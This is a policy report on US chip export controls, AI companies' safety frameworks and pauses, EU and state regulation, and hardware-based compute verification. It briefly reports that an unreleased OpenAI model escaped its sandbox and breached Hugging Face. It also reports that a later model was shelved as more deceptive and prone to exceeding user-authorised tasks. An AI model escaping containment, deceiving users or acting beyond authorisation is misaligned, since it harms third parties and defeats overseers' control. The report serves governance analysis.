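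The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its affiliates rule six weeks after issuing it. The suspension was part of a truce in which China postponed new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need.

China bought few of the licensed chips. Beijing refused to approve H200 purchases because it wanted companies to use domestic chips, The Daily Upside reported. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2026 that the company had conceded the Chinese market to local firms, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). The first H200s arrived that summer but made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Sales of licensed chips of that generation reached $2.4 billion the following quarter, and then Nvidia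 stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### The position in late 2026

Policy changed direction again on November 16, 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. The rule also requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a higher risk that buyers would pass chips on.

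The new rule came when it did partly because lawmakers were asking about Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore that the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating since 2024. The administration was also divided over chip sales, and Bessent had challenged Lutnick at a White House meeting earlier that month, according to a CNN report cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit, three days after the new rule, produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

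On November 30, Nvidia said it would support limits set by Congress on which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) called this a pivot for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had long lobbied for looser rules. Then Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his first public support to three chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the defense package. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Another would require tracking of exported chips. The third would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied governments 150 days to match the American rules. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December.

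The same legal powers can apply to American developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models for several weeks.

### Sellers, laboratories, allies and security agencies

Chip sellers lose customers when export controls tighten. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends licensed sales to China by arguing that a ban would give Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected market to grow in.

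American AI laboratories have the opposite interest, because the controls help them compete with Chinese developers for users and with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei also worries about the danger of AI, and that motive is hard to separate from the commercial one because both support the same policy.

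Allied governments may share the American concern about China, but their companies lose sales under controls that Washington designs. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the third bill so that ASML could ask for American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban.

Security agencies don't profit from chip sales, but they share control of the export rules with trade officials, so the rules may not stay steady. In 2025, those officials were negotiating with China over tariffs and rare earths.

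### What the controls did to China's computing power

China has much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, as of October 2026, China had about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, and the United States had 72%. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

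China would probably have more compute without the controls. Before the 2023 revision, China and the other places affected by the controls accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue, compared with China's 10% share of compute since 2022. The comparison is rough, because the quarter included other countries and some customers may have been stockpiling, but it suggests that the controls kept China from buying a large part of the chips it would otherwise have bought.

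Smuggling weakened the export controls, but they still limited China's access to advanced chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total AI compute.

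Domestic chips have replaced some of the missing imports. The Financial Times expected Huawei's AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). Nvidia earned $89 billion from data centers in a single quarter of that year, and the difference in computing power is even larger.

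| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Epoch AI calculates from these estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the high end of the uncertainty range. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Much of its production up to 2025 relied on foreign parts, including memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

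### What they did to the capability gap

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it in July 2026, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies usually publish benchmarks that suit them, but the earlier estimates of a gap of about six months don't depend on Moonshot's choice of benchmarks.

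The gap has both narrowed and widened while the controls were in force. CAISI found in 2026 that it was widening, but independent measurements showed it roughly constant, according to The Decoder.

None of this shows that the controls failed. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's modified chips until November 2023, and a developer may take a year or more to turn new chips into a better model. A country short of compute can also concentrate it on a few large training runs. The shortage would then mainly reduce how many experiments its researchers run and how many customers its companies serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which fits that explanation but could equally reflect lower prices.

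The controls have had a large effect on compute, but their effect on capability is unknown. They may have kept a six-month gap from narrowing to three months, or they may have made little difference so far.

### The distillation dispute

Chip controls cannot stop a follower from learning from the leader's models. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026).

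Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

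American officials have reason to blame copying rather than admit that their controls did little, just as Chinese companies have reason to credit their own engineers. If the American official is right about copying, tighter chip controls would widen the gap less than their supporters hope, because Chinese developers could keep learning from each new American model.

### Money or strategy

The reversals since 2025 could mean either that the controls erode when they cost powerful companies money or that the government adjusts them as its strategy changes.

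Nvidia's H20 chip is the best evidence that export controls erode. The April 2025 restriction on selling it to China cost Nvidia billions of dollars and lasted three months, although neither the chip nor its possible military uses had changed. The payment of 15% of the price to the American government is also hard to explain as security policy, since it doesn't make the chip any less useful to a Chinese laboratory or army.

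Other changes look more like strategy. The 2023 revision went ahead even though Nvidia had so much revenue at stake. The terms for the H200 put American customers first and withheld the best chips, which would fit a strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips without giving up the lead. Huang argued openly for that strategy, though it may be wrong. Officials also loosened rules in exchange for trade concessions, which was strategic but had little to do with AI.

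But the tighter controls that lasted cost Nvidia little. In 2023, it could sell its chips in other countries. When it endorsed limits in November 2026, its latest Chinese sales of $2.4 billion equaled about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast for the quarter. The H20 restriction, the clearest example of a tighter control that hurt Nvidia, didn't last.

Both explanations are partly right. The ban on selling China the most advanced chips has lasted since 2022 under presidents of both parties, which is hard to explain if commercial interests alone decide policy. Companies and trade negotiators have had much more influence over the rules for chips just below that limit. The law makes these rules easy to change because the bureau can tighten or loosen them without first asking for public comment. An 18-month ban passed by Congress would be a better test of whether controls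 last, since the president could not lift it by telling officials to approve licenses.

A safety rule would probably face more pressure than these controls because it would delay the leading American laboratories' own models. Companies that now support chip controls could therefore oppose the rule alongside the chip sellers.

### A reason to build without American chips

Export controls widen the leader's lead by restricting the follower's chip supply, and in Gan's model a wider lead helps an agreement last. But the controls also give the follower a strong reason to build its own supply, which in the same model makes an agreement less likely to last.

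Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that stronger American controls correlate with faster Chinese chip development, and that scarcity encouraged Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. The correlation doesn't show how much of that development the controls caused. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, and rising demand for AI would have attracted investment in Chinese chips anyway.

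Beijing's refusal of the H200 is more revealing because the chip is far better than China's own. Beijing had good reason to refuse it, since the United States had blocked one chip in April, allowed it in July and might change its mind again. The United States cannot make China depend on American chips again by loosening its controls.

The controls also lose value as a bargaining tool as Chinese production grows. If each doubling of compute is worth the same to China, access to 3 more units is worth two doublings when China makes 1 unit itself, but only about 0.8 of a doubling when it makes 4. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that this leverage will last several more years, which matters for proposals to offer China chips or trade in return for restraint, such as the one in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026).

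A promise to lift the controls also has to be believable. If China stopped a training program or let its own chip industry shrink, it would give up something lasting in exchange for chip access that a later administration, or the same one, could withdraw within weeks. This is Powell's commitment problem with the leader's promise in doubt, and each reversal since 2025 has made it worse.

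## How AI companies and governments have treated costly safety rules

American chip controls mostly cost the companies that sell hardware, whereas rules on how developers train, test and release models cost the developers. Companies and governments have written many rules for developers since 2023. Some are company policies that outsiders can't enforce, and others are laws with fines. In June 2026 the US government also ordered one company to cut off access to two of its models. Easy compliance is weak evidence that a rule will last, so in each case it matters how expensive the rule had become when a company or government had to decide whether to uphold it.

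### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework for advanced models, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

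Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which the company later broadened. Williams and Freund compare versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards.

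Anthropic also made smaller changes. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. These changes were minor and public, but they show how a company that writes its own rule can change it just before having to follow it.

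The promise to pause disappeared on February 24, 2026.

| Version | Pausing | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Implied duty to pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | Anthropic may loosen them if a less careful rival reaches a threshold |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No duty to pause | Anthropic keeps some safeguards regardless; it recommends stronger ones for the whole industry |
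| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic "remains free" to pause | The same |

Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

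Compliance had not yet become very costly when Anthropic changed its policy. Anthropic said that ASL-3 had come at a reasonable cost, and it kept those safeguards, but it dropped promises about more capable models that it had not yet built. It rewrote the rule before it had to choose between obeying and breaking it, so an observer who watched only for violations would have missed the most important change in the policy.

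A company that pauses alone gets S, the payoff from waiting while a rival advances. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would be bad for everyone because less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed reductions, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if other companies do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If every company had a policy like the new one, they might all keep the weaker safeguards even though they would prefer the stronger ones. With the payoffs from Gan's model, a company should strengthen its safeguards first if it thinks there is more than a 21% chance that its rivals will follow (0.4/1.9). A company that expects less than that will wait, and so will its rivals.

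Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy but was responsible for the impression that it was binding. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund took a milder view because they had never thought a pause likely and because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

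Concern for its reputation did not make Anthropic keep its promise, though the damage to its reputation may make its later promises less useful. The policy kept changing, and Anthropic (2026) listed nine versions by July.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the scale to two levels, High and Critical, and added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

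Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the rival. The announcement would make it harder to weaken safeguards unnoticed, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

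In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it might pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said Google's own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

The three leading American developers made their promises more dependent on what rivals do within about seven months. Over the same period, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank toward its low point in early 2025. That fits the prediction that close races make leaders less careful. But companies also copy each other's policies, which would produce the same pattern without any influence from China.

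These revisions are in tension with a promise the companies made in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. The criteria come from industries with long experience of managing dangerous technology and are more demanding than the Seoul text, so a company could score low without breaking its promise. But the low scores show that companies could meet much of the promise on paper with little detail about what they would do.

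Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes another pledge that lapsed. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, leading AI companies signed an accord promising to limit AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and there was no effort to replace it at the next conference.

The newest voluntary pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page text, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for internal controls, a dedicated safety team, outside auditors and an independent board committee. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories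 had already adopted several of these practices. High compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the accord constrains them, as with Downs and colleagues' easy treaties. Outside auditors could still make a difference if they published findings that a company wanted to hide.

### Europe postpones its duties

The EU's AI Act is legally binding and backed by heavy fines. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them by 16 months. It also delayed similar duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. Companies therefore never had to bear the main costs of these duties on the original schedule.

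EU lawmakers made that decision under several pressures. Chatham House, a British research institute, attributes Europe's wider retreat from AI safety to industry lobbying, fear of American retaliation and worries about growth. The European Commission also argued that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they needed to comply. The missing standards justify some delay, but the other pressures may also have influenced the decision.

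Kraus traces the retreat to before President Trump's second term. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had Mistral, a startup that had raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a former minister and Mistral co-founder, warned that the costs of the Act "could kill Mistral". This case complicates the idea that the leader has the most to lose from a safety rule. France was far behind the United States, and the prospect of catching up gave its government a reason to oppose a rule it had helped to propose.

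The same amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that use AI to create fake nude images. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. Few powerful developers depend on such apps, so they lost little from the ban.

The EU offered developers of general-purpose models a voluntary code of practice that they could use to show they were meeting the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

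Meta is still bound by the EU's AI Act even though it refused to sign the code of practice. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, or about $5 billion at Meta's 2024 revenue. The code partly selects for companies that were already close to compliance, since they have more reason to sign, as with the treaty article that von Stein studied. The Act's fines matter more for companies that don't sign, and it won't be clear how firm regulators are until they have to decide whether to fine an important developer.

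### State laws and the attempts to override them

American states have passed laws on advanced AI, while Congress has not. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

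A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a little over two hours of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2025, when the company was earning more than $333 million a month by Kraus's account.

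SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable while they are in effect, but the company can change them if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after the law took effect. It had already put its legal duties in a separate document, and OpenAI later did the same with its Frontier Governance Framework. Keeping the documents separate protects a minimum standard from changes in voluntary policy, but it also means the law doesn't cover the more ambitious and costly promises.

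New York weakened its RAISE Act before the law's effective date of January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature had agreed to cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million and to bring the text closer to California's law.

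The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House proposal for a national framework would also override them, but it was not yet law in July, when AGORA, a database of AI policies, recorded its text in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

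The Senate vote is some of the best evidence that domestic law can resist powerful interests. Much of the industry wanted a single, light federal standard, but governors and legislators of both parties objected to losing their authority. They cared about states' rights at least as much as AI safety, so they might not defend a federal safety law in the same way.

Companies have spent heavily on these fights. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to Chatham House. In the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. But developers are divided over regulation. In February 2026,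 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order built the structure a workable system would need but failed to make it mandatory. J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was designed to avoid ordinary rulemaking.

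Within days, the government used that discretion on Anthropic. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, which under export control law imposes a license requirement on one company simply by notifying it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports his stated fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

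Anthropic disabled both models the same day. Two weeks later, the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter). DW reported that the remaining restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

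Anthropic's compliance with the order is the clearest case of a developer obeying an expensive rule that it had not written. The company lost the use of its two best models for up to 19 days. It complied because the order was legally binding; neither its reputation nor its own safety policy required it to.

The order is much weaker evidence that such a rule would last, because one official could impose it and lift it without a vote or a public procedure. Members of Congress asked who would decide when to restore access, and whether the department would apply the same control to other developers through formal rulemaking (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall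 and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further evidence that the country needed more stable regulation.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the United States has a de facto licensing system for AI models. The June order disclaims any license requirement, and a company may release a model without waiting for the government. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as de facto licensing. A company that knows the department can shut off a model by letter has a strong reason to ask before releasing one, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

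The government had not published the voluntary framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, and few of them would notice if officials stopped examining models or started approving all of them.

### Developers that held back their own models

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026. Alex Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework called for halting development if a model reached that level before the company had specified adequate safeguards.

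A voluntary rule seems to have worked here, even though OpenAI has said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But the company also had other reasons to stop. A model that attacks outsiders exposes its developer to lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI was also short of chips. By September 11 it had released GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers, which makes a pause less damaging to the company.

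OpenAI also acted late. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organizations' systems.

Later that September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. Those faults also make a worse product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve it. The company was willing to give up a planned release, but the delay was short. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, stricter requirements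 continue to slow its releases.

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The company might extend the delay if progress was too slow by January (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

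Anthropic had dropped its duty to pause nine months earlier, so it chose this delay freely. Six weeks is about a quarter of the estimated six-month gap between American and Chinese models, so the sacrifice is noticeable but would not end the United States' lead.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, or may have been reacting to something else, such as rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading cannot show how they would respond to a six-month delay while a rival was ahead.

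### Appeals for a common slowdown

Many people inside AI companies want a slowdown that covers everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company backed him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Siddiqui noted that rivals might struggle to agree on one.

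These appeals are consistent with each company preferring mutual restraint to a race but not wanting to stop alone. Making them required very little sacrifice, because the companies kept building models while their leaders asked for a slowdown. The appeals are therefore weaker evidence of commitment than the pauses.

Competition law makes voluntary coordination harder. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Even if the suit has no merit, it gives a cautious company a reason to avoid promising its rivals anything specific. A law that imposed the same limits on all of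 them would remove that problem.

Amodei outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the wait Amodei would require of all companies (Nolan). The difference is a rough measure of how much restraint a company will accept without a guarantee that its rivals will too.

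Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. The charge has some basis in theory, because a limit that slows everyone equally would help preserve Anthropic's position near the front. But the proposal would also be sensible if the danger were as great as Amodei thinks. If Anthropic fell behind, whether it still supported the limit would help settle the matter.

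In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, evaluators would need no license, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company's later public essay was more demanding than the draft, though the criticism may have moved Anthropic toward stricter proposals.

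OpenAI has also proposed shared rules. In September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It later suggested a series of capability thresholds, at each of which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. It has not yet specified where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

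### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on even less than the companies have. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a November dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The Shenzhen summit that November produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

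Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking a rogue AI system's attack for a deliberate attack by the other. It costs both governments almost nothing and does not require either to build less, so each can keep using it whichever country leads. It would fail if a government preferred to hide an incident, which is a risk because the incidents most worth reporting might also be the most embarrassing.

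Deeper cooperation would face the obstacles that Chatham House describes. The United States sees no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty when it could do so at home, and China will not let outsiders inspect model weights and training. The September meeting also dealt with tariffs, rare earths and a trade truce that the two leaders extended by only two months. A dispute over any of these could interrupt AI talks.

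### What kept or ended each rule

The explanations in the last column are judgments, since companies and governments usually have several motives and publish the most flattering one.

| Case | Cost at the time | Who decided | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its duty to pause | Low, but expected to rise | Anthropic | Self-interest in a race |
| OpenAI pauses training | High | OpenAI | Self-interest and reputation after a breach |
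| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Moderate | OpenAI | Self-interest and reputation |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Moderate | Anthropic | Reputation and concern about risk |
| White House accord | Low | Companies and the president | Reputation |
| EU postpones high-risk duties | About to rise | EU lawmakers | Economic interest |
| SB 53 takes effect | Low | California | Legal force |
| Anthropic's models withdrawn | High | Commerce Department | Legal force |
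| US-China incident channel | Low | Both governments | Shared interest |

The timing of the changes is more revealing than the number of rules that survived. Anthropic and EU lawmakers each revised a rule shortly before it would have become expensive to follow, and New York reduced its fines before its law took effect. Counting violations would miss all three changes. The months before a safety rule's costs begin are therefore important for judging whether it will last.

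These cases cover about three years and only a handful of companies, which react to each other's decisions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses both came after a run of alarming incidents in 2026, so they may reflect unusual public attention that will fade. Outsiders also learn mainly about the restraint companies choose to announce. A company that quietly waived its own rule or dropped a dangerous model would not appear in the table.

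No leading developer has yet obeyed a costly rule for months while a rival overtook it. Anthropic might soon face a small version of that choice. It must decide in January 2027 whether to extend its delay, and it has promised a policy on the pace of development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If a competitor has released a clearly stronger model by then and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be better evidence of lasting restraint than anything a company has done so far.

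## Monitoring and limiting AI through computing hardware

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses in 2026, outsiders mostly had to trust them. To check such a promise, a government needs something it can observe. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which anyone can copy in seconds, or a model's abilities, which a company can keep secret until release. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in buildings that can use a power plant's entire output. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare to each other.

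Inspectors can count chips however far ahead the leading developer is, and a new government can't quickly hide a data center full of them. But the count is useful only while chips largely determine what an AI system can do.

### From counting chips to switching them off

A registry is the least demanding design because nobody would have to change what their data centers compute. Chipmakers would record every advanced chip they sold, and governments would tell each other where their large data centers were. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that an international body keep the registry. They expect national intelligence agencies to look for missing chips, much as these agencies already look for secret nuclear facilities. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting is no substitute for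 outside checks.

Smuggling under American export controls gives a rough idea of how many chips a registry might miss. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling and of China's share of AI compute imply that around 3% of the world's compute got past the controls. If the Chinese government wanted the chips found, a joint registry should miss fewer, because the government would be helping to find them.

A registry shows where chips are but not what they are doing, so inspectors would also need records of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 proposal, describes a way to check records without trusting the other side's chips:

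1. Devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. Inspectors later choose some of the traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility.
3. The facility compares the data with the hashes and checks whether the work complied, without exposing the data to the inspectors.

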